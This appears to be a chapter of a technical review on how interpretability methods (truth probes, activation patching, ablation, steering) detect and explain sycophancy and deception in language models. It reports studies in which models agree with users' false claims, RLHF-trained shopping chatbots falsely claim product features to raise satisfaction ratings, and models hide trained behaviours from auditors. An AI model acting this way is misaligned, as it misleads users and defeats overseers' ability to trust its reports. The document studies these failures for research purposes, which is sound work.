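In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a blunter instruction to say false things than opposite day. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to label statements "True" or "False" under an honest prompt, a neutral prompt and a prompt telling the model that it was dishonest and must assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama labelled 97.1% correctly under the honest prompt and 10.3% under the deceptive one.

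Long and colleagues then trained probes on the activations just before the answer to predict the label each prompt called for. At layer 16 of Llama, probes built with the method of Bürger and colleagues were right about 83% of the time under the honest prompt, 86% under the neutral one and 79% under the deceptive one. Long and colleagues conclude that the model retains the facts and reverses its answer in later layers.

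Part of that conclusion follows from the results. Under the deceptive prompt, the required label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts the label also separates true statements from false ones once you reverse its sign. The model must therefore still represent the information needed to tell them apart. But the researchers trained new probes for each prompt, so their results can't show whether the truth direction stayed the same or flipped. Lampinen and colleagues could see a flip because they kept the probe fixed.

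Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that describe each set of activations with a few active features out of many thousands. In Llama, the average features under the deceptive prompt moved sharply away from those under the honest prompt between about layers 10 and 16. The honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same features throughout, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A few features turned almost fully on or off depending on the prompt, including one at layer 16 that was active almost only under the honest prompt.

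But these averages combine true and false statements, so a feature that responds to the word "dishonest" in the prompt would shift them even if the representation of truth had not changed. The researchers ran no interventions that could distinguish the two possibilities.

### Did Gemma change its mind?

Lampinen and colleagues' results could mean that Gemma updated its belief, that it represented what someone in its current role would consider true, or that the probe stopped measuring truth.

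An updated belief would explain why the answers and the representations changed together, and why the change mostly stayed within the topic under discussion. It would also fit the shifts in stated positions that Geng and colleagues found after long texts and debates. Some evidence suggests that truth directions play a part in ordinary inference. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed supporting or contradicting sentences before a claim and found that probe readings generally responded to them. They also moved the representation of a premise along such a direction to test its effect on the conclusion. Their results suggest that these directions help the model use information in its context, but contexts that should not have affected a claim's truth often changed the reading too.

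The two-sided argument is hard to explain as a change in belief. Gemma would have had to change its mind about its own consciousness with every speech, which is less plausible than a gullible listener being persuaded by each speaker in turn. The partial recovery after the self-criticism is also hard to explain this way, since the user had offered no new information about chakras.

Lampinen and colleagues favor the explanation that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing. They cite the swings in the argument, the weak effect of stories, and the similar results from replayed and live conversations. The swings are the best evidence, because a belief update could explain the other two nearly as well. A transcript may persuade someone who only reads it, and a sensible reader does not treat science fiction as evidence.

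Under the definition of belief used here, a representation that depends on the model's role could still count as a belief within that conversation. The practical difference is whether it persists when the role changes. If Gemma had come to accept the claims about chakras, the reading should stay the same when Gemma is asked to argue the other side, but if it was only playing a role, the reading should change.

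### Roles that leave the reading alone

The role-play reading also has a problem, because models can play other roles without reversing a truth probe. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe partly on orders to answer wrongly, much as Lampinen and colleagues used opposite day. When a short system prompt made the models play characters such as a flat-earther, the probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.900 on all three models, including Gemma 3 27B. The probe could still detect Gemma's usual representation of the facts while the model played a character who rejected them.

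In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters. They compared falsehoods each character would have believed with falsehoods on similar topics the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that an invisible aether carries light waves. With a detailed system prompt, the model adopted the character's identity in every identity test, but the truth probe scored the two kinds of falsehood almost the same.

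The role did have a small effect. The prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, but least for the character's own false beliefs, which the probe still classified as false. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message, where the model might treat them as someone else's claims, but they report that putting them in the model's own reply made no significant difference.

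They also trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods that a character would have endorsed from ones the character would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. So a model can represent what Darwin would have accepted separately from what is true. However, this probe may partly detect famous old mistakes, because the endorsed falsehoods were real misconceptions and many of the rejected ones were invented.

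On contested questions, a role can still shift a truth probe's output. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) uses probes for truth and morality to compare liberal and conservative personas in eight models. All but one of the statistically significant differences between the personas were in the expected direction.

Gemma's representations reversed in the conversations but not under a short character description, possibly because only the conversations contained the model's own earlier claims. It may also matter that Gemma was playing a conscious or divine version of itself in the conversations, whereas Darwin and a flat-earther are clearly other people. Gemini kept the identity of Qwen but not those of fictional characters, which fits the second explanation. The experiments also differ in topic, wording and the position at which the probe reads the activations. Applying both teams' probes to both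 sets of material would help show which difference matters.

### When the probe stops measuring truth

If the probe had failed completely, it should have misclassified general facts too, but it mostly classified them correctly after the two main conversations. It is harder to rule out that the probe tracks what the current speaker believes instead of what is true. Opposite-day training separates truth from what the model is expected to say, but not from what a character believes, because someone playing the game still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth. A probe that tracks the speaker's beliefs could perform well in that training and then reverse when the speaker is a mystic who believes in chakras.

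Opposite day was also a weaker test on consciousness, the topic that mattered. Under the script, Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell to 11.8%, so it was reversing nearly all its answers. Its accuracy on consciousness questions fell only to 45.5%, so the script separated the expected answer from the factual one less cleanly there.

Jayabahu found that a probe can separate truth from the expected answer in one task and fail in a closely related one. He changed his secret-bit task so that the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities instead of reading it in the prompt. On one version of Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on the original task with both allies and rivals scored as low as 0.282 on the changed task. New probes trained on the changed task reached 1.000, so the information was there, but the old probe's direction no longer decoded it correctly.

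*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding context also changes the direction that separates true from false statements in a model, and usually widens the separation. A probe trained without the context could therefore misclassify statements that the model still separates clearly. Lampinen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, and found that it often misclassified even general facts after a long conversation.

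Their steering experiment shows that a direction's effect on behaviour can reverse too. In the activations just before the answer, they found a direction that predicted whether the model would say "Yes", then added it to the activations. With no earlier conversation, this made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to the chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to say "No". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar with and without the conversation. Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another.

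This experiment does not establish what caused Gemma's false answers in the main conversations. The main probe reads the activations at a "Yes" or "No" that the researchers supplied, and activations at that point can't cause the answer that precedes them. The steering used a different direction at an earlier position. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that asking the question may change the role, and that they tested only a few conversations. Those conversations show that a reading can reverse, but give little idea of how often it does in ordinary use.

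### Reading the probe in the Sydney conversation

In Gemma, the probe's reading changed along with the answer when the user insisted, so an investigator can't assume that insistence changes only what the assistant reports. A lie detector that checked for a mismatch between the two would not have flagged Gemma's false claims about chakras. This is a problem for monitoring whichever of the three interpretations is right.

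It also limits what an investigator can infer from a probe that marks the Sydney answer as true. Training may have given the assistant a false belief, or the conversation may have changed the reading within a few messages. Applying the same probe in a new conversation helps to distinguish these two explanations. If the probe marks Sydney as false there, the earlier reading depended on the conversation.

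The capital of Australia is an ordinary fact, like the ones that stayed stable in Gemma, but it is also the subject of the dispute, like the ones that reversed. None of the Gemma conversations included a user arguing about an ordinary fact. *Not One Belief* (2026) tests a closer case by training a probe on the model's first answer to a question and keeping the probe fixed while the user replies. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept. This could mean either that the representation changed or that the probe follows the model's chosen answer.

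The investigator can separate the three explanations by continuing copies of the Sydney conversation in different ways. In one copy, the user asks the assistant to argue for Canberra in a debate and supplies no new evidence. If the probe then marks Canberra as the capital, a role explains the change better than a new belief does. In another, the investigator uses the probe to score questions about the capitals of Canada and Brazil, which nobody has disputed. If those scores have also reversed while the assistant still answers the questions correctly, the probe is probably at fault.

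## Patching, ablating and steering to find the cause

Suppose a trustworthy probe marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false while the assistant is agreeing with a user who claims this. The activations contain the information that the user is wrong, but the model may not be using it. To learn what produces the answer, an investigator has to change the activations while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

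### Three interventions and their controls

Activation patching combines two runs of the model. In the calm run, the user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant is about to say Canberra. In the pressured run, the user has insisted on Sydney and the assistant is about to agree. The investigator saves the activations from the calm run, copies some of them into the same place in the pressured run, and lets the model finish. If the model now answers Canberra, the false answer depended on the activations that the patch replaced.

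Many patches move the model only part of the way back. Researchers therefore measure the effect in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of "Canberra" minus the logit of "Sydney":

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_pressured) / (Δ_calm − Δ_pressured)

If Δ is 4 in the calm run, −2 in the pressured run and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, so the patch has undone half of the change.

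Ablation removes a component's contribution instead of replacing it. The investigator can set an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many texts. Using the average usually disturbs the later layers less. Projection ablation removes only the part of the activations that lies along one direction. Steering adds a direction to the activations.

Any large disturbance can change an answer, so each method needs a control.

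| Method | In the Sydney conversation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Copy the output of a few heads from the calm run into the pressured run. | Copy the same number of other heads whose outputs are about as large. |
| Ablation | Silence the heads that seem to carry the user's claim. | Silence other heads of similar size. Check that the model still answers ordinary questions and still agrees with users who are right. |
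| Steering | Add a direction that separates honest replies from dishonest ones. | Add a random direction of the same length, and test the model's general ability. |

If silencing a head changes nothing, the head may still matter, because other heads can sometimes do the same work.

### Where the wrong answer takes over

Wang and colleagues gave seven models of similar size multiple-choice questions, each with a user's opinion that was always wrong. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. To follow the answer as it formed, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. They then rescaled the logits of the four options at each layer:

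score(*x*) = (*l*_x − *l*_min) / (*l*_max − *l*_min)

The leading option scores 1 and the weakest scores 0. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores with and without the opinion were similar up to about layer 10. They separated between layers 16 and 19, where the user's answer became the leading option.

The researchers also compared the model's full set of next-token probabilities with and without the opinion. The two sets stayed close through the middle layers and diverged sharply only near the end, after the preference had already shifted. Wang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy first appears as a shift in preference and then as a deeper change in representation. But they calculated both measures with the logit lens, which shows what the model is about to output, so they would miss a representation of truth that hasn't yet affected the choice of words.

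To test for causation, the researchers patched the layer where they judged the divergence greatest, which was layer 32 of 32 in Llama and layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. Copying activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and copying them the other way raised it to 47%. This shows that the late activations cause the answer, but not whether the user persuaded the model or only pressured it, because a patch so close to the output would restore Canberra in either case. The evidence for a turning point around layer 19 is still only correlational.

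### Which heads carry the user's opinion

An opinion can affect the model's computation before the logit lens shows the effect. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for this earlier step by comparing three versions of each question. A question might, for example, include the options (B) Sydney and (D) Canberra.

- In the plain version, the model answers D.
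- In the opinion version, the user says "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers B.
- In the swapped version, nobody states an opinion, but Canberra is now labelled B and Sydney D. The model again answers B, this time correctly.

The model's answer changes from D to B in both altered versions, but only one contains an opinion. Anything that matters in both probably helps the model retrieve an answer, and anything that matters only in the opinion version probably has to do with the user.

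The researchers copied activations at the final position from the plain version into each of the other versions, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the swapped version had almost no effect before layer 17 and restored the original answer from then on. Patching the opinion version began to restore the original answer around layer 12. So information about the user's opinion reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

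Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. Before layer 17, a few heads, which they call opinion heads, affected the answer only when the user had stated an opinion. The heads that mattered from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both versions, which suggests that they retrieve whichever answer the model is going to give. The researchers had kept only questions that the model answered sycophantically, so the rate of sycophantic answers started at 100%. Copying the outputs of four opinion heads from the plain version cut it to 13.5%. Silencing a single opinion head raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most six points. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the effect was spread across more heads.

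These heads might just copy a word from the user's message, as the weights that Shapira and colleagues pruned might. Chen and colleagues therefore had the user describe the wrong answer without naming it, as someone might call Sydney "the city with the famous opera house". Eight of the ten most important heads were the same as before, and eight of the ten were also the same when the model first answered correctly and the user then proposed something else, as in the Sydney conversation.

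Another experiment tested what the opinion heads carry. The researchers took two unrelated questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copied a head's output from the first to the second. If the head carried the answer itself, the first question's wrong answer should become more likely as an answer to the second. Patching a retrieval head had this effect, but patching an opinion head had only about a fifth of the effect. The opinion heads therefore seem mainly to carry a pointer that later heads use to look up the answer the user named.

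The mechanism was different when the user only asked "Are you sure?" and proposed no answer. Only four of the ten most important heads were the same. Several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer, and the researchers think these heads suppress it. This looks more like an override, in which the model still represents the right answer as it switches to a wrong one. Investigators can't assume one mechanism explains every kind of pressure.

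Post-training seems to strengthen the response to opinions without creating it. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B were also among the ten strongest in the base version. Their average effect as a group of ten was more than twice as large in the assistant version, while the strongest retrieval heads had almost the same effect in both.

These results trace the cause of the false answer through the model, but they don't separate persuasion from pressure. Patching the opinion heads is like deleting the user's remark from inside the model, so it should restore "Canberra" in either case. The model can also carry a pointer to the user's answer without judging that answer to be true. In the Sydney conversation, the user's objection can't alter the activations at the assistant's earlier "Canberra", because attention heads only move information forward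 through the text, but it can change how the model uses that earlier information at later positions.

### Heads that respond to falsehood

Pandey studied heads that respond to the user's error instead of the user's opinion. One set of prompts had the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", where X was sometimes wrong. Another set, which used different facts, asked whether a statement was true or false. Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", although the model judges statements rather than making them.

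Pandey ranked the heads on each task by how much each head's average output differed between right and wrong answers. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and 13 of the top 15 on one task were also in the top 15 on the other. About one would overlap by chance (15 × 15/208 ≈ 1.08). Across twelve open models from five companies, the two tasks shared 40% to 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%. Pandey also told seven of the models to lie, and 25% to 74% of the top heads for that task were also among the top heads for sycophancy.

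Silencing these 13 shared heads raised Gemma-2-2B's agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81% while barely changing its accuracy. In a related comparison, silencing the shared heads shifted the logits more than six times as far as silencing other heads with equally large weights. Projection ablation had a bigger effect in Gemma-2-27B, where removing the direction that separates wrong users from right ones raised agreement from 10.5% to 100%.

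The heads Pandey found in Gemma suppress agreement, while the ones Chen and colleagues found promote it. Chen and colleagues suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness rather than opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing right opinions with wrong ones. The two findings are compatible, since a model that sometimes resists a user and sometimes gives in could have both kinds of head.

### Do the models register the error?

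Pandey concludes that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway". That conclusion requires the signal to be present when the model gives in, which the Gemma results don't establish. Pandey compared prompts from wrong users with prompts from right ones, regardless of how the model answered. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of the wrong users, so most of the signal could come from prompts where it was about to disagree.

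A head that separates wrong users from right ones at the end of the prompt may just be preparing the model to answer "no" instead of "yes". Pandey reports that one end of the shared direction in Gemma favours words such as "neither" and "none", and the other end favours "yes" and "agreed". Removing such a direction could make the model agree simply because it can no longer say no.

Pandey found that opinions on matters of taste, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, involved many of the same attention heads as factual claims, but a direction almost at right angles to the factual one. This is evidence against a general signal for agreeing or disagreeing. The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is weak, though, because the model agreed with more than 90% of these opinions, so its answers can't have varied much between prompts.

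Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. It agreed with every wrong user in Pandey's test set, so a difference between its activations for wrong and right users can't reflect a choice between "no" and "yes". Yet a probe trained on that difference ranked false statements above true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The probe may have detected a slightly less confident "yes", but even that would mean the user's error affected the model's activations although the model always agreed.

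Silencing the shared heads in Qwen lowered agreement with wrong users by 61 points, whereas in Gemma it raised agreement. The Qwen result doesn't fit Pandey's account well, because if these heads only detected the user's error, silencing them should not have made the model agree less. In Qwen, they may also carry the user's claim.

Pandey also cites Qwen3-8B, which scored 50% both before and after the silencing, as a model whose accuracy survived, but it had no measured ability that the silencing could have reduced. Each question supplied one right and one wrong answer, so a model that guessed, or called every statement true, would also score 50%. Since Qwen3-8B also agreed with every user, it may have been answering "yes" and "true" to everything, or the method of reading its answers may not have suited it. Gemma-2-2B, at 69%, and Qwen2.5-32B, which went from 68.5% to 67.5%, are valid tests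 of whether accuracy survives.

Even the Gemma result fits the account only in part. Silencing the shared heads did not make the model worse at judging statements, though it should have if the model recognises false statements through those heads. Either other heads can detect falsehood when the shared ones are silenced, or the shared heads respond to falsehood but are not needed to detect it.

### Why the probe results differ

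Pandey's transfer scores are also much higher than those Ying and colleagues found between ordinary truth and sycophantic lies, but the two studies tested different things.

| | Pandey | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Prompts from users who are right or wrong | True and false statements of several kinds |
| Test examples | True and false statements | Replies in which the model had switched to an expert's answer, and replies in which the expert had backed its first answer |
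| Position read | The end of the prompt | The whole reply |
| AUROC | 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, 0.61 in a fourth | 0.59 and 0.62 in two Llama chat models |

The gap is more likely to come from the tasks than from the type of probe. "Am I correct?" and "true or false?" both require the model to judge someone's claim, so a probe should transfer fairly easily between them. Ying and colleagues looked for signs of disbelief in the model's own reply after it had given in. Pandey attributes the gap to the type of probe, arguing that a probe fitted to the full activations learns details of its own task, whereas a difference of means keeps what the tasks share. But Pandey describes the probe behind these scores as a logistic regression on the full activations, the method Ying and colleagues used. The layer also matters, since Pandey's probe scored 0.83 at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.67 at layer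 14.

Both results can be right, because a model may distinguish wrong users from right ones as it reads the question and still show little sign of disbelief when it agrees.

The evidence for an override is also weaker in larger models. Pandey used the logit lens to compare prompts on which a model gave in with prompts on which it resisted. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral 7B, the gap between the two groups peaked before the final layer and then shrank, which Pandey interprets as the model detecting the error and then overriding that detection. In Llama 3.1 70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, so there was no sign of a separate override. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on either 70B Llama model, and patching those heads closed only about 13% of the gap between the two runs.

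Pandey's study is good evidence that many models can distinguish a mistaken user from a correct one. It is weaker evidence that a model disbelieves its answer each time it gives in. For the Sydney conversation, the investigator would need to compare cases where the assistant agrees with a mistaken user to cases where it agrees with a correct one, so that the answer is "yes" in both.

### What retraining leaves in place

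Meta's retraining of Llama 70B cut agreement with wrong users from 39% to 3.5% but barely changed the overlap between the heads for sycophancy and the heads for judging statements. Of the top 72 heads for sycophancy, 57 were also among the top 72 for judging statements in the older model, and 51 were in the newer one. Removing the direction that separates wrong users from right ones raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the retraining masked the mechanism but did not remove it.

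That explains only part of the improvement. With the direction removed, the newer model would still agree about 30% of the time and the older one about 50%, so the retraining must also have changed something that doesn't depend on this direction.

Pandey also ran a controlled version of the experiment on Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-2B. The training used 1,000 pairs of replies and made the preferred reply in each pair more likely. The user was wrong in half of the prompts and right in the other half, so the models couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and, on these prompts, from 52% to 28% in Gemma. The AUROC of probe transfer fell only slightly, from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. In a sham version of the training, Pandey shuffled which reply counted as preferred, and the scores changed by no more than 0.002.

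The training therefore changed what the models said much more than the signal that the probe detects. Training can also make a model more sycophantic. Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B that other developers trained on preferences, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, although the heads' importance for the two tasks was almost as closely correlated as before. If the Sydney assistant works the same way, its developers might teach it to stand by Canberra without changing how it represents the capital.

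### Steering models toward honesty

If a model has a correct belief but doesn't state it, steering it toward honesty might make it state the belief. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in code, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two versions, which differed only in a closing instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers found the honesty direction by fitting a logistic regression to the activations from the two sets of replies.

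The simplest method adds this direction to the activations at every position. A more selective method changes only the activations on the dishonest side of a boundary:

*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*v* if ρ < *m*, and otherwise *h*′ = *h*

Here *h* is the activations at one position, *v* is the honesty direction with length 1, and ρ is how far *h* lies along *v*. The boundary is *m* and the target is *s*. If *m* = 2 and *s* = 6, activations with ρ = −1 move up by 7, while activations with ρ = 3 don't move. A third method reflects activations across the boundary, so those furthest on the dishonest side move the most.

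All three methods raised the model's score on MASK but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Steering method | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Move to a target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Add a fixed amount | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 75.5% | 78.9% |

The transfer is impressive because the direction came from scenarios about admitting mistakes, while the MASK items cover many other subjects. The reflection method achieves most of the gain without a large loss of ability.

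But this doesn't prove that steering let the model express a belief it had been hiding. The direction separates an instruction to report truthfully from an instruction to deflect, so steering may just weaken the pressure in the prompt. In the researchers' test, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when instructed to deceive. Moving activations to the target raised the score to 77 when they steered both the prompt and the reply, but only to 42 when they steered the reply alone, so much of the effect depended on changing how the model processed the prompt. In the Sydney conversation, this kind of steering might weaken the effect of the user's insistence, which would make the model answer "Canberra" again even if the user had actually changed its belief.

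Evasive replies and missing beliefs also raise MASK scores. A model that has lost 16 points on MMLU may answer the belief questions less consistently if the steering is also active during those questions. It would help to know how many of the extra MASK points came from replies that stated the model's belief outright.

A model with a known false belief would make a better test. Suppose developers trained a model to believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, and a company's system prompt told it to say Canberra. Steering that makes the model say what it believes should lead it to answer Sydney. If it still answered Canberra, the steering might be favouring accurate or familiar answers over honest ones.

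The researchers' results on AuditBench come closer to showing that steering can expose something hidden. AuditBench consists of models that other researchers trained to have an unusual behaviour and not to admit it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour about 42–44% of the time without steering, and about 83–91% of the time when it could steer the model toward honesty. Researchers knew what these models were concealing, though it was a behaviour and not a belief about the world.

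Steering toward honesty can also lower a model's honesty score. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) found that steering a single layer lowered the MASK score of Qwen2.5 7B from 27.0 to 24.4 and that of Qwen2.5 14B from 23.4 to 20.9. Spreading the steering over many layers, with the most in the middle, raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 20.8 to 38.0. Their controls distributed the same amount of steering differently across the layers but didn't replace the honesty direction with a random one, so they show that the choice of layers matters, but not how much of the improvement is specific to honesty. A direction's effect can also reverse during a conversation. One that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" later made it more likely to say "No".

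### Where written reasoning settles on a false answer

An investigator can also intervene on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, by keeping the text up to a given sentence, letting the model continue from there many times, and counting how often it ends with a false answer. If 10 of 50 continuations end that way without the sentence and 40 of 50 do with it, the sentence largely determined the answer. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, applied this method to four models in situations that reward deception, such as bluffing at cards or selling a faulty car. Depending on the model, only 16% to 58% of the deceptive reasoning contained a sentence that raised the rate of deception by more than 30 percentage points, and the first such sentence came on average 57% to 67% of the way through. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied science questions on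 which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and found that the decisive sentences in one model clustered 5% to 15% of the way through. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model has to work out that bluffing would help it, whereas the user's suggestion is in the prompt from the start. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up as the model writes and isn't determined by the prompt alone. If the Sydney assistant had written "the user lives there, so they would know", this method could show whether that sentence determined the answer, but not whether the assistant took it as a reason to believe the user or used it as an excuse to agree.

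## Comparing a model before and after it is trained to please

Patching and steering alter a single run of a finished model. To find out what training contributed to the Sydney answer, an investigator can instead give the same conversation to checkpoints that the model's developers saved during training.

Post-training usually has at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies in which a rater preferred one to the other. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns those preferences into a reward and trains the model to increase it, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

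1. Choose two checkpoints that differ by one stage of training.
2. Put the same questions to both, with the same wording, answer options and background facts.
3. Record what each checkpoint claims.
4. Measure what each one believes with a different kind of question, which the training did not reward.

If the later checkpoint tells users that Sydney is the capital of Australia but still sends ambassadors to Canberra, training changed its report. If it also sends them to Sydney, training probably changed its belief. An investigator who recorded only the claims couldn't distinguish the two cases.

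### How satisfaction can reward a false claim

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots for an online shop where customers can't check what the chatbot tells them. A customer asks which of three products has some feature, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot has a list of every product's features, but the customer sees at most the prices. Llama 3.1 70B played the customers, deciding what to buy and then picking the better of two conversations. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons.

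They also scored each purchase. Buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution, but a customer who is told that one does is 95% sure it is true.

| The chatbot's reply | What the customer expects when rating it | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| "None of them has 8K." | Buys nothing: 0 | 0 |
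| "The cheapest one has 8K." | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90 | −1 |

A customer who rates the chat as it ends is rating the expectation that the reply created, so the false reply scores higher than the honest one. Rating after delivery would reverse this. Satisfaction rose throughout Llama 2 7B's training, while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. Both rose when the researchers simulated the outcome and showed it to the rater before the rating. So the falsehoods came from collecting ratings before the rater could see the outcome, not from reinforcement learning as such.

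A rater who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital would similarly reward the assistant for agreeing, since the rating comes before anyone acts on the mistake.

### Claims about a missing feature

*Machine Bullshit* tests the same shopping models more closely. Its title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Liang and colleagues took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, changing only what the chatbot's private list showed about the cheapest product. In one version the list showed that the product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the third it didn't show either way. They chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to find the feature there, which gives the chatbot the strongest incentive to claim the feature falsely.

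Another language model classified each reply by whether the chatbot claimed the feature was present, claimed it was absent, or expressed uncertainty. The results for Llama 3 8B are below, as percentages of replies.

| What the list showed | Claimed present, before → after | Uncertain, before → after | Claimed absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
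| Not specified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |

Llama 2 7B changed in the same way. It claimed an unspecified feature 22.3% of the time before the training and 79.1% after. It claimed an absent feature 18.8% of the time before and 70.9% after.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the training increased deception more when the fact was unknown than when it was unfavourable, but this depends on the measure. In Llama 3, false or unfounded claims rose by 64 percentage points when the fact was unknown and by 56 when it was unfavourable. The relative increase was larger when the fact was unfavourable, with such claims becoming almost six times as common, compared with four times when it was unknown. The researchers' test compares odds, which rose more in the unknown case (about 21-fold, compared with about 16-fold).

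They summarised the whole table with Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories go together:

V = √(χ² / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of replies, and χ² measures how far the table departs from one in which the claims are unrelated to the facts. (The 2 applies to tables with three rows and three columns.) V is 0 when the claims are unrelated to the facts and 1 when the facts fully determine them. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269 after training, though the trained model still claimed a feature more often when the product had it.

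These figures count only explicit claims, so they miss replies that mislead without a false statement, as Mary's answer about her ex-boyfriend did. In one scenario, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three products have one, and the list doesn't specify what filter the third, which is the cheapest, has. Before the training, Llama 3 named the two suitable products and pointed to the cheaper one, at $302. Afterwards it recommended the third, at $268, as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". Replies that misled by selective truth were associated with purchases worth 0.49 less before the training and 0.89 less after it, on the scale from −1 to 1.

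### The Bullshit Index

Cramér's V compares claims with facts. To compare claims with beliefs, Liang and colleagues defined the Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

For each statement, the model's belief is the probability it gives to the statement being true, and its claim is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it doesn't. The average belief is μ₁ for the statements it asserts and μ₀ for the rest. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, the share of statements the model asserts is *q*, and the ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims is *r*.

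A model might believe four statements to degrees 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. It could assert only the first two, which are likely by its own estimate, or it could also assert the third, which is unlikely by that estimate.

| | Claims 1, 1, 0, 0 | Claims 1, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁ | 0.85 | 0.633 |
| μ₀ | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| σ | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| √(*q*(1 − *q*)) | 0.5 | 0.433 |
| *r* | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| **BI** | **0.01** | **0.35** |

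On the shopping scenarios, the training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), a little less than the difference between the two columns.

A dishonest model can also have a low index. If the model in the example asserted only the two statements it thought unlikely, *r* would be −0.99 and the index would again be 0.01, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do. Liang and colleagues therefore also look at the sign of *r*. The index would be undefined for a model that asserted every statement, because there would be no unasserted statements over which to average its beliefs.

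The index can also rise when the claims stay the same. Suppose the model keeps asserting the first two statements, but training swaps its beliefs about the second and third, so that its beliefs in the four statements become 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The index then rises from 0.01 to 0.86. A higher index after training therefore shows that the model's claims match its beliefs less closely, but doesn't show whether the claims or the beliefs changed.

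### Uncommitted or confused?

Liang and colleagues argue that the training changed what the model claimed, leaving it uncommitted to the truth rather than confused about it. Their best evidence comes from comparing replies at similar levels of belief. After the training, the model claimed that features were present much more often than before, and the increase was largest where its belief in them was low.

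The way they measured belief limits this conclusion. They asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered "yes" and "no" as numbered options, and took the probability of the first token as its belief. When the list didn't say whether the product had the feature, neither option was right. The question about the chatbot's claims did allow for uncertainty, so in those scenarios the index compares a claim that could be yes, no or uncertain with a forced guess between yes and no. The 84.5% of replies that claimed an unspecified feature were certainly unfounded, but it is harder to say that they contradicted the model's belief.

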